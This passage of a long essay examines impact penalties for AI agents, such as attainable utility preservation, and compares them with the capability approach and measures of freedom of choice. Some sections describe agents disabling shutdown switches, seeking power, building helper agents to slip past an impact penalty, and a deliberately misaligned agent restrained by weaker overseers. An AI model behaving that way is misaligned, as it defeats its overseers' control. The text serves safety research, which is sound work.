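| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results are good for an agent that had no information about green cells, but they are uneven. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. It failed in the third task, where the world changes by itself, wandering about and usually earning nothing. Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked well when more than two worked poorly, the reverse of what they had seen in the gridworlds. They suspected that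 AUP's penalty was partly helping the agent learn its task, which would explain why it sometimes earned more reward than the agent without a penalty. They scored the agents in the same environments they had trained in.

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a close relative, with possible next tasks in place of AUP's auxiliary goals. Without the imaginary second agent, its bonus is

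$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

*F(i)* is the probability that task *i* comes next, *V<sub>i</sub>(s)* is how well the agent could do it from state *s*, and *D(s)* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The task of reaching a single state can stand in for more complicated tasks, since an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. Rewarding reversibility is the special case in which the only possible next task is to return to the starting state.

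The learned version of this method sampled only ten future tasks at a time. In the Sushi world, adding the imaginary second agent reduced interference with the person's food from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. But the method lacks AUP's protection against resisting shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, the second agent can complete no future tasks, so the real agent has no bonus to lose by disabling the switch.

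### Do goals rise and fall together?

Two arguments support treating the agent's options as a proxy for ours. The older one is that an agent's prospects for different goals are correlated. In one of Turner and colleagues' everyday examples, someone who goes hiking cannot reach the airport as quickly. Death rules out nearly every goal, and moving faster helps with most of them. So preserving the agent's ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals should usually preserve its ability to achieve the correct one too.

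The experiments give this some support. If goals were unrelated, the designers would have had to draw an enormous number at random before finding one that resembled "avoid side effects", but five were enough. One was enough in SafeLife, though the choice of goal still mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random formula for turning the screen into a number, the penalty cut side effects by 48% in the task with random sources of new cells and only slightly in the others. Turner had no formal explanation for the correlation in 2019, and told AXRP that the later work on power began as an attempt to find one.

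All of this evidence compares different goals pursued by the same agent. Protecting people also requires a correlation between what the agent can attain and what a person can attain, which none of the experiments measures.

Preserving the agent's attainable utility helps people if they can correct the agent. When they notice a mistake and give it the right goal, their loss is limited as long as it can still achieve that goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models this as a game in which the agent learns the true objective only after a delay, and shows that it should meanwhile stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. On AXRP, Turner agreed with Filan that the method implicitly relies on people's ability to correct the agent, since otherwise it will keep doing the wrong thing in a modest way. Even with correction, the agent's success has to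 be worth as much to the person as their own would be. Turner pointed out that this isn't always so, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than you can.

### The crate under AUP

Suppose the robot has left its crate on the ramp and γ is 0.996, as in the gridworld tests. One of its auxiliary goals gives a single reward of 1 for delivering a parcel to the library. The robot must now take two steps to carry the crate back to the loading bay before it can use the ramp. If the delivery used to take *n* steps, its value falls from 0.996<sup>n</sup> to 0.996<sup>n+2</sup>, a drop of about 0.8% for any *n*.

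Goals with a reward at every step give a similar figure. Turner and colleagues proved a limit on how much any goal's value can differ between two states if the agent can move from each to the other. For rewards between 0 and 1 and states two steps apart, the limit is just under 2, out of a possible total of 250. The limit is useful when an agent moves furniture and can easily move it back, but it also keeps the penalty for blocking the ramp very small.

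Suppose, in AUP's favor, that blocking the ramp delays every auxiliary goal by two steps, that the robot is penalized for this once, when it puts the crate down, and that leaving the crate in the storeroom carries no penalty. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for blocking the ramp is about 0.005. At this discount factor, taking the crate to the ramp is worth about 0.008 more than taking it to the storeroom, so the robot still blocks the ramp. The designer would have to raise λ to about 1 to change the robot's choice. The penalty would be even smaller if the robot could pursue any of the auxiliary goals by another route.

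We can apply the same formula to Ana's goals, giving equal weight to being in each of her four places. Her prospects of reaching the library and the meeting hall drop to zero while the crate stays where it is.

| | Robot | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Change for a goal that needs the ramp | −0.8% | −100% |
| Average change over all goals | At most 0.8% | About 50% |
| Penalty with λ at 0.67 | At most 0.005 | About 0.33 |
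| Where the robot leaves the crate | Ramp | Storeroom |

If Ana could tell the robot to move the crate, she would lose little more than the robot's two-step delay. But she doesn't control the robot, and its options are a good proxy for hers only to the extent that she does. Its designers may be able to correct it at any time, but she cannot get upstairs until they do.

Turner has described a more extreme version of this, in which someone seizes your settlement, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The occupier can farm the land or leave and give it back to you, so can still get you what you want, but you can do very little with the land yourself. A measure of what the occupier can attain would include your getting the land back, even if the occupier never intends to leave.

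### Catastrophe and power

Turner's second argument does not require people's options to track the agent's in this way. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and a catastrophe is something that destroys our ability to get what we want. The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they control the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take control from people only if it wants more power for its own goal. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power will leave people's prospects largely intact, and its designer needs no model of what people want.

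*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) supports the link between goals and power by proving that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids deactivation. If an agent has to choose between two separate sets of outcomes, the larger set is more likely to contain the best outcome for a goal picked at random. But most goals don't require maximum power. As Turner explained on AXRP, someone who can teleport to all but one place on Earth usually has no reason to spend time upgrading the teleporter.

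Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the claim that theorems like these show AI is likely to be an existential threat. Even if the conjecture is true, removing the incentive to seek power may not remove the danger. Joe Collman made this point in a comment on Turner's post. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive if they had some. Turner had also allowed for catastrophes with other causes, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war.

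Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a problem with the idea of an objective catastrophe, Turner's term for one that destroys many different agents' ability to get what they want. An AI that avoided only such catastrophes would still have an incentive to dethrone humans, since that would hurt humans in particular. Turner replied that the idea was just a useful concept, and that the plan was not to have an agent optimise for it directly. But AUP has the same difficulty with harm that falls only on people. The post describes a traumatic event that leaves humans unable to pursue their goals and every other agent unaffected. Turner counts this as a loss of human power. If an AI caused it and its own abilities stayed the same, its AUP penalty would be zero.

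The conjecture is also about catastrophes, but most side effects are much smaller. The robot gains no power by blocking the ramp, so an agent that never sought power could still block it and keep Ana from reaching the upper floor.

The two arguments favour different penalties. If goals are correlated, the designer should protect many of them against loss, but if the danger is power, gains matter more. Later in 2020, Turner proposed a version based on the second argument. The agent's own task became the only auxiliary goal, and the agent was penalised only for becoming better able to pursue it. Leaving a crate on the ramp doesn't make the robot any better at clearing crates, so under this version even the 0.8% penalty disappears.

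Turner has since become less hopeful about using AUP to restrain very powerful systems. Turner writes in the dissertation that it does not present an approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. On AXRP, Turner worried that even if λ gave perfect control over impact, companies would compete by allowing a little more impact each time, until one eventually allowed too much.

### Power held by a second agent

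AUP can also fail to limit power, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out. The penalty measures only what the agent itself can attain, so it would miss the power of a second agent that the first one built. The second agent could share the first one's goal, gather resources, and restrict the first agent so that its measured abilities barely change. Armstrong thought this undermined AUP more than relative reachability, which is meant to stop the agent from losing options, because a powerful helper doesn't take any options away but does let the agent get around AUP's limit on gaining power.

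Turner replied that using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal would remove much of the incentive, because a helper that held the agent back would also make it worse at its task. Armstrong answered that the problem was more general, since an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what the formula counts as attainable. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some other design would avoid the incentive. Earlier objections to AUP had proved fixable, so Turner did not think this one doomed the approach.

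Armstrong's objection and the ramp problem have the same cause. The formula measures only one agent's options, so it leaves out both the power a helper gains and the access Ana loses.

### Replacing the agent's options with overseers' scores

Recent work keeps the form of AUP's penalty but drops attainable utility. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limits of the original: the agent has to compute the best possible value for every auxiliary goal, nobody knows how to choose λ to meet a safety target, and there is no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. They replace the auxiliary values with scores *q<sub>i</sub>* from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or any other method that gives each action a number. With *a<sub>0</sub>* as a cautious default action, the penalty is

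$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest utility after subtracting λ times this penalty. The system then adjusts λ after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the observed loss, α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen safe actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss settles at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided sufficiently cautious behaviour is safe.

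On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the method allowed weaker overseers to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that tracks unethical choices, it substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. In both cases, the violation rate was close to the target.

This could protect Ana without assuming that her options resemble the robot's. An overseer that counted the places she can reach would give 4 to the loading bay, 4 to the storeroom and 2 to the ramp, so the robot would be penalized only for the ramp. But someone would have to think of including that overseer. They would also have to count Ana's lost access as a violation, because otherwise λ would keep falling while the robot blocked her way. The guarantee also covers only the average over all actions, so a robot could meet a 5% target even if every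 violation affected Ana.

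## What the capability approach asks an agent to protect

An overseer that counted the places Ana can reach would measure her options rather than the robot's. But the count would give the post room the same weight as the meeting hall, and it wouldn't fall if she could still get to either of two places but no longer to both in one afternoon. The capability approach, which economists and philosophers have been developing since 1979, describes more fully what a person is free to do. They wanted a better way to judge how well people's lives are going and how justly societies treat them. A low-impact agent needs much the same description to protect people's options.

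### Functionings and capabilities

Amartya Sen introduced the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", by comparing two people who have the same resources, one of whom is disabled. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, the disabled person can do less with her resources and has to spend some of them on a wheelchair to get around. Comparing their happiness doesn't help either, because if she is easy to please and the other person is hard to please, a policy of equal happiness would give more to the person who needs less. Sen concluded that measures of resources and happiness both leave out what each person is able to do and be.

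Sen gave the idea a formal notation in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). *Development as Freedom* (1999) is his most comprehensive account, according to *Sen's Capability Approach* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Martha Nussbaum developed her own version in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Creating Capabilities* (2011). In her version, governments owe every citizen a minimum level of certain capabilities.

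A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in a meeting, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference with Gandhi's fasts against British rule in India. Gandhi and a famine victim were both undernourished, so they had the same functioning, but Gandhi could have eaten. A robot that tracked only what people do would therefore miss some of the harm it causes. If it blocked the ramp on a day when Ana meant to stay in the café, her day would look the same, but she would have lost the freedom to leave if she changed her mind.

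Having a capability also means being able to do something, not just being allowed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. Similarly, the community centre's rules allow Ana into the library even when a crate blocks her way.

Sen distinguishes the freedom to pursue one's own well-being from agency freedom, the freedom to pursue any goals one has. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous places may be worse off but still value being free to do it. Suppose Ana goes to the meeting hall to argue for a neighbour's housing claim and comes home exhausted. A robot that protected only her health and comfort would have no reason to keep the ramp clear for that trip.

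Even a complete account of someone's capabilities leaves out part of her freedom. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who decides to go out for the evening and is then ordered to go out by people who claim authority over her. She does what she would have done anyway, but the order violates what Sen calls the process aspect of her freedom. A robot that picked Ana up and carried her to the library without asking would violate the same aspect of her freedom, even if she was already on her way there.

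### Conversion factors

People differ in what they can do with the same resource. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a bicycle gives its owner mobility only if she can ride it, her society lets women cycle and there are decent roads. These conditions are called personal, social and environmental conversion factors.

The crate on the ramp changes only an environmental conversion factor. Ana has the same wheelchair, income and body as before, but she can no longer use the wheelchair to get upstairs. An audit of her possessions, her health or the building would find no damage, even to the ramp.

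Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, recommend using conversion factors to work out how an AI tool affects people's capabilities. They compare AI tools with a law that keeps children in school until they are eighteen. The law may do little for girls in a neighbourhood that disapproves of educating them, or for children who live too far from a school. Similarly, an AI tool can work as its designers intended and still not benefit some users.

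Sen adds that what people can do with their resources depends partly on what others have. He cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what everyone else wears. An AI could therefore reduce someone's capabilities without touching her or her surroundings. If a booking assistant became so popular that the centre stopped taking bookings at the desk, a member without a phone would lose access to the meeting hall.

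### The capability set

Sen's notation describes a life, or a part of one, as a list of functionings. *Beneficent Intelligence*, by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, adapts it to AI. The functionings of person *i* are

$$\vec{b}_i = f(\vec{x}_i;\, \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a bundle of resources, *c<sub>i</sub>* describes the person's own characteristics, and *f* is a way of using the resources. London and Heidari added *s<sub>i</sub>*, which describes the society she lives in, including its infrastructure and social norms. At the moment of choice she can pick among the bundles within her reach, *X<sub>i</sub>*, and among the ways of using them, *F*, but she cannot pick her characteristics or her society. Her capability set contains every list of functionings she could achieve:

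$$Q_i = \left\{ \vec{b}_i \in B_i \;\middle|\; \exists f \in F,\ \exists \vec{x}_i \in X_i : \vec{b}_i = f(\vec{x}_i;\, \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i) \right\}$$

*B<sub>i</sub>* is the space of functionings that could matter to some plausible plan of life.

Each member of *Q<sub>i</sub>* is a combination of functionings, and this affects how much the crate costs Ana. Suppose she has time to visit two of her four places in an afternoon. She can choose from six pairs while the ramp is clear but from only one when the crate is on it, the café and the post room. Ben can still choose from six. Ana has lost half of her places but five-sixths of her possible afternoons. (Counting is only one way to compare two sets of options, and a disputed one.)

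Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, gives a simpler formula that is closer to the measures used in AI. Each person has a set of actions, *C<sub>i</sub>*, that change the world from one state to another, and she can perform them in sequence. Her capability in world *w* is the value to her of the best world she can bring about:

$$V(i,w) = \max_{f \in C_i} v(i, f(w))$$

This resembles the attainable utility of the previous section, except that the maximum is over the person's own actions. Parikh's example is two men who have the same income and want to see a film a mile away. One is disabled and can get there only at substantial cost, if at all, so his *V* is lower even though both are sitting at home with a coffee. But *V* depends only on the best option, so if Ana likes the café more than anywhere else, the crate on the ramp doesn't change her *V*.

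### London and Heidari's two conditions

London and Heidari define an interaction as any way another person or an AI system changes someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. The affected person doesn't have to use the system or even know it exists. By this definition, the robot interacts with Ana when it puts the crate down, even if she is at home.

They then propose two conditions that every morally permissible interaction must meet. The first concerns basic entitlements. If a person has at least one way to live that meets a minimum level of every basic capability, the interaction must leave her with at least one such way. This condition is weak, so blocking the ramp for an afternoon would probably meet it.

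The second condition concerns what the person herself wants from life. London and Heidari give each option a list of scores, *v<sub>i</sub>*, with one score for each of her considered goals. One option beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. *M(Q<sub>i</sub>,v<sub>i</sub>)* is the set of options that nothing else available to her beats. If *Q′<sub>i</sub>* is her capability set after the interaction, the condition is

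$$M(Q_i, v_i) \subseteq \left\{ \vec{b} \;:\; v_i(\vec{b}') \succeq v_i(\vec{b}) \text{ for some } \vec{b}' \text{ in } Q'_i \right\}$$

So for each of her best options, she must still have an option that serves every goal at least as well. London and Heidari have whole ways of living in mind, but a single outing can illustrate the condition. Suppose Ana cares about seeing friends and having a say in local affairs.

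| Outing | Friends | Local affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 3 | 0 |
| Meeting hall | 1 | 3 |
| Library | 1 | 1 |
| Post room | 0 | 0 |

No other outing beats the café or the meeting hall, so both are among her best options. With the crate on the ramp, no remaining outing gives her a score of 3 for local affairs, so the robot has violated the condition. If she had lost only the library, the robot would not have violated the condition, because the meeting hall is at least as good for both goals. Unlike Parikh's maximum, this test protects the meeting hall even if the café is her favourite. It still doesn't protect the library, which she may want more next year.

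A large enough task reward outweighs an impact penalty, but no reward makes an interaction permissible if it violates a condition of this kind. The second condition may be too strict for daily life, however. Somebody who takes the last seat at a meeting also removes one of Ana's best options, and hardly anyone would call that wrong.

London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without picking up a phone, but for many people this new option doesn't advance their plans. An AI assists a person only if it improves her basic capabilities or her ability to live as she thinks best. A robot that offered Ana new playlists would therefore not make up for the blocked ramp.

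The rest of their model describes how help goes wrong. Suppose a son wants to install a monitoring system in his elderly mother's home. If he values her safety and she values her privacy more, installing it against her wishes is unjustified paternalism. If he gets her to agree by threatening to withdraw his support, he is coercing her, and if he hides how much the system records, he is deceiving her. If he installs it for money without regard to her goals, he is exploiting her. London and Heidari treat all of these as forms of domination, in which one person has enough power over another to make her choices serve his ends.

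The robot in the community centre does none of these things to Ana, because its task doesn't involve her choices. A designer who checked only for manipulation and coercion would approve of the robot, so for side effects the two general conditions matter more than the list of failures. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and developers. They do not intend anyone to turn it into an automated check, and they expect anyone who tries to face serious ethical and technical difficulties.

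### Five tests for a target

The capability approach suggests five questions to ask about any set of options that an agent might preserve:

- Do the options belong to persons?
- Does the measure count the conversion factors that decide what each person can do?
- Do people have reason to value the options?
- Can a person have them together?
- Does the verdict stay the same when people lower their hopes?

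The requirement that options belong to persons comes from the approach's moral starting point. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, insists on treating each person as an end, and nobody as a mere means to the ends of others. This principle excludes measures of what the robot can do, such as state reachability and attainable utility, which both take a maximum over the agent's policies. It also excludes averages that hide who has lost what, since Ben's access to the library does nothing for Ana.

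Both measures also count only the agent's conversion factors. They would fall if the robot damaged one of its wheels and could no longer climb the ramp, but not if Ana's wheelchair broke and the robot could still get everywhere and repair the wheelchair.

Sen's phrase "reason to value" matters because some options are trivial, such as a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid, and others are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the ability to pollute, and Ratti and Graves mention the ability to become a hitman. Relative reachability with equal weights protects good and bad states alike. If the robot removed a can of petrol that someone had left in the library, it might no longer be able to reach states in which the library is on fire, and would be penalized for that. AUP's random goals have the same problem, since some reward fires.

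Someone may have two options but be unable to combine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who can take a job with long hours or look after her children properly, but not both. As a smaller example, suppose Ana's friends meet in the café from two until three and a residents' meeting starts upstairs at three. If the robot washes the ramp from two until four, she can go up early and miss her friends, or see her friends and miss the meeting. A formula that scored each of her goals separately, as AUP scores the robot's, would show little or no loss. State reachability does slightly better, because a state describes the whole world at one moment, including what several people are doing. But it also scores each state separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that reaching one may rule out another.

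The last test concerns adaptive preferences, which have shrunk to fit what a deprived person can get. Nussbaum, following Sen, argues that women's preferences have often adjusted to their second-class status, so asking women how satisfied they are favours the existing order. An AI that learned what matters to people from their behaviour could similarly overlook damage it had done itself. Suppose a robot weights each place by how often Ana goes there, and she used to visit each of the four places five times a month. The upper floor then has half the total weight. After a month with a crate on the ramp, she has made no visits upstairs, so the upper floor has no weight and the robot incurs no penalty for leaving the crate there.

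| Test | Reachable states | Agent's attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Options belong to persons | No | No |
| Conversion factors | The agent's only | The agent's only |
| Reason to value | Only if someone sets suitable weights | Only if someone picks suitable goals |
| Available together | Only within a single moment | No |
| Unaffected by lowered hopes | Yes, unless the weights come from people's behaviour | Yes, unless the goals come from people's behaviour |

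Both measures pass the last test only because neither depends on what anyone wants. Learning weights from people, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested, could improve their results on the third test but might make them fail the fifth. No choice of weights would improve their results on the first two.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objections

The capability approach still needs an account of which options people have reason to value, and Nussbaum offers a list of ten central capabilities. A person should be able to live a life of normal length, in good health and with her bodily integrity respected. She should be able to use her senses and her mind, form emotional attachments, and plan her own life. The list also includes affiliation with other people, a relationship with animals and nature, play, and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum derives these capabilities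 from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. She holds that a society, however rich, is not fully just unless it guarantees all ten to every citizen at some appropriate minimum level.

The ramp affects several items on the list. Bodily integrity includes "being able to move freely from place to place", the library serves the capability for thought, and the meeting hall serves affiliation and political control over one's environment. A robot that used the list would have a reason to keep the ramp clear even before anyone asked Ana what she wanted.

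Nussbaum argues that Sen needs a list too, because freedom in general is not a coherent goal. One freedom often limits another, as when a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are unjust in themselves, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. The strength of people's desires is also a poor guide to importance. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little to keep their vote, but only the vote is a matter of basic justice. When she raised such cases in a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself but that people can use it badly, as some men use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because a freedom to discriminate is unjust by definition.

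Sen objects to a single list of capabilities that theorists fix for every purpose and all time, but not to lists as such. He helped to create the United Nations' Human Development Index, which rests on a very short list, and he has discussed many others. A capability missing from a fixed list gets zero weight in every calculation, however circumstances change. In 1947, newly independent India could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but the internet has since made such communication an important capability. Public argument also reveals freedoms that earlier lists left out. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles.

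The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended, has revised it, and words it abstractly so that legislatures and courts can fill in the details. Byskov argues in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) that treating the choice as either philosophical or democratic makes the approach harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Byskov has counted at least fourteen methods for selecting capabilities, several of which combine philosophical and democratic selection.

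The difference matters for a machine, though, because designers could write down the headings of Nussbaum's list in advance. The machine would still have to interpret them. The words "move freely from place to place" don't settle whether a crate blocking one building's ramp for an afternoon is a serious matter. The machine would need local standards and knowledge of how its actions affect people with different bodies and circumstances. This is less demanding than modeling each individual. To keep the ramp clear, the robot only has to know that some visitors use wheelchairs, not that Ana is one of them.

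Nussbaum's list also fits badly with a penalty that adds up weighted losses. She holds that a society may not neglect one of the ten capabilities to promote the others, and that losing a basic entitlement differs in kind, not only in size, from other losses. In a weighted sum, a big enough gain in speed or convenience outweighs any loss. A designer who followed Nussbaum would need a separate limit on the loss of each capability for each person.

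Sen's answer would require the machine to track what a public discussion had concluded and when people had changed their minds. The weights would have to be visible and open to argument, because Sen considers explicit discussion of values an advantage of his approach and opposes hiding them in a "mechanical formula". Learning the weights from people's clicks or ratings would not be enough, because such data records what people prefer but not which preferences would survive scrutiny by others.

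Another problem with relying on discussion alone is that some capabilities have to be secure before the discussion can be fair. If the centre's members meet in the upstairs hall to decide which places the robot should keep accessible, Ana can't attend while the crate is on the ramp. Nussbaum similarly thinks pluralism requires a fixed commitment to freedom of speech, association and religion. Sen himself expects certain basic capabilities to appear on every relevant list, and has written since 1979 about the ability to move about. A robot in a community centre should probably start with a short list of basic capabilities and let the members add to it.

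### The charge of paternalism

Critics worry that either method lets someone else decide what is good for a person. Sen's phrase "reason to value" doesn't remove the worry, because philosophers read it in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives three readings. On the first, Ana has reason to value the library if she has thought about it and concluded that it is valuable. On the second, she has reason to value it if she would reach that conclusion after proper reflection or discussion. On the third, the library is valuable whatever she thinks of it. The second and third readings allow others to overrule her, and the third does so explicitly.

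The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that the approach protects capabilities and leaves the person to choose the functionings. Nussbaum's example is the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support the right of citizens to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but having the right to vote does not. Similarly, a robot that keeps the ramp clear doesn't make Ana go upstairs. The reply doesn't fully apply to infants and people with severe brain damage, who cannot make some choices for themselves, so others have to protect their nutrition and health directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that some paternalism may be unavoidable.

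The objection becomes more serious when an AI guards against adaptive preferences, since it then has a reason to disregard what people tell it. Suppose that after a month with the crate Ana says, "Leave it there, I never go up anyway." She may have lost interest in the library, or she may have given up hope of reaching it. If she has lost interest and the robot clears the ramp, it wastes a few steps and she can ignore the ramp, but if she has given up hope and the robot leaves the crate, she stays shut out of the upper floor. So it is usually safer for an agent that only preserves options to assume that people may still want them. This argument does not cover an agent that also tries to revive her interest in reading.

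London and Heidari allow paternalism in rare cases. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one is so absorbed that she steps onto a train going the wrong way. The other pulls her off. This is justified because he knows where she wants to go, she doesn't know which train it is, there is no time to tell her, and any harm he does her doesn't outweigh the inconvenience of taking the wrong train. London and Heidari warn that people are likely to misjudge what others value, and they don't recommend designing AI systems to act this way.

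The reply about capabilities is also weaker when someone wants to give up an option. London and Heidari describe a person who installs software to stop himself from sending messages when drunk. He deliberately leaves himself fewer options that evening. An AI that protected his option set without exception would refuse to install the software, or switch it off when he asked at midnight. To treat him properly, it would have to know that he chose the restriction himself and had thought about it while sober, but *Q<sub>i</sub>* contains neither fact.

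## How to measure the freedom in a set of options

An agent penalized for reducing people's capabilities needs a way to measure how much freedom a set of options contains. Parikh gives the example of a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line to a nearby city. The pool would let some residents swim and the bus would let others reach jobs, so the town needs a measure that covers both. Economists have proposed such measures since at least the 1970s, and the simplest is to count the options.

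### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what someone has to believe to end up counting. They wrote *A* ≽ *B* when set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* when it offers more, and *A* ∼ *B* when the two offer the same. They assumed that the ranking is transitive and proposed three axioms for finite sets:

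- **No choice:** {x} ∼ {y}. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- **Monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {x} ≽ *B* ∪ {x}, for any x in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their ranking unchanged.

Only one ranking satisfies all three:

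$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

Ana's four places show why. By the no-choice axiom, the café alone offers as much freedom as the library alone. By independence, adding the post room to both gives {café, post room} ∼ {library, post room}. The post room alone also offers as much freedom as the meeting hall alone, and adding the library to both gives {library, post room} ∼ {library, hall}. So the two places at street level offer as much freedom as the two upstairs, and similar steps work for any two sets of the same size. A larger set always offers more freedom, because independence extends monotonicity to larger sets. For example, {café, post room} ≻ {café}, so adding the library to both shows that three places offer more freedom than two.

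On this ranking, a crate on the ramp reduces Ana's freedom no more than a crate that shuts her out of the café and the post room. Two new vending machines at street level would fully make up for losing the library and the hall.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, says they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, which showed that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected. They thought the faulty axiom was independence. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car. The no-choice axiom says that they are equally free. If both can now also use a red car, independence says that they are still equally free, although the first can choose between a train and a car and the second can only choose the car's colour. Van Hees proved that counting is consistent with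 weaker versions of independence, which take similarity into account, only if all options differ from each other equally.

### Similarity and diversity

One fix is to group similar options and count the groups. Pattanaik and Xu proposed this in 2000, but their method treats any two options as either similar or not, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Other economists measured a set's freedom by the distance between its two most different options. Van Hees points out that, by this measure, a country that allows only the most extreme opinions on the left and right has as much free speech as one that also allows everything in between.

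Van Hees tried to keep Pattanaik and Xu's approach while making independence depend on distance. If two sets are equally free, adding the same option to both should give more freedom to the set it is further from. This rule can produce a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and an option's distance from a set is the gap to the nearest holiday in it. The sets {1} and {4} are equally free by the no-choice axiom. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding it gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. Two weeks is one week from the nearest holiday in both sets, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But adding two weeks first and three weeks second gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3} by the same reasoning. Van Hees found similar contradictions when he used the furthest option, the average distance and several other definitions, though some of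 these contradictions needed different axioms.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from attributes instead of distances. They were thinking mainly of biological species, but the method works for any options. Each attribute *A* is identified with the set of options that have it, and λ<sub>A</sub> is its weight. The diversity of a set *S* is the total weight of every attribute that at least one of its members has:

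$$v(S) = \sum_{A\,:\,A \cap S \neq \varnothing} \lambda_A$$

Each attribute counts only once, however many options share it. Suppose being a car and being a train each have a weight of 4, and each colour of car has a weight of 1. A set with a blue car and a red car then scores 6, and a set with a train and a red car scores 9. The red car adds 1 to a set that already contains a blue car and 5 to a set that contains only a train.

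The weights are hard to find. *Diversity*, by Nehring and Puppe, explains that *n* options have 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 possible attributes, which is more than a million for twenty options. Comparing those twenty options in pairs would be much easier, since it takes at most 380 comparisons. But Nehring and Puppe proved that pairwise comparisons are generally enough only if the attributes do not form a loop, and even Ana's building has one. The café and the post room are both at street level, the café and the meeting hall both offer company, and the post room and the hall are both places to deal with official business, so each pair shares something that the third place lacks. Nehring and Puppe also cite an argument by Baumgärtner that measuring diversity presupposes some value judgement.

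### The best option under an uncertain future

Sen also rejected the no-choice axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office, and compare a case where he may only walk with one where he may only hop on one leg. He has one option in each case, but he thought it absurd to call himself equally free in both. Sen insisted in 1988 and 1991 that how much an option adds to freedom depends on its worth, so nobody can judge a person's effective freedom without considering what the person prefers.

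Van Hees replies that preferences determine how valuable freedom is, not how much of it there is. Even if he is right, an impact penalty has to measure the value, since its purpose is to prevent harm. The simplest way to include preferences is to score a set by its best option, as Parikh does, but this ignores the other options.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a set of options now and one option from it later. A larger set is worth having because she may not know what she will want. If *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability that she will have preferences *s*, and *u<sub>s</sub>(x)* is the worth of option *x* under those preferences, the value of set *A* is

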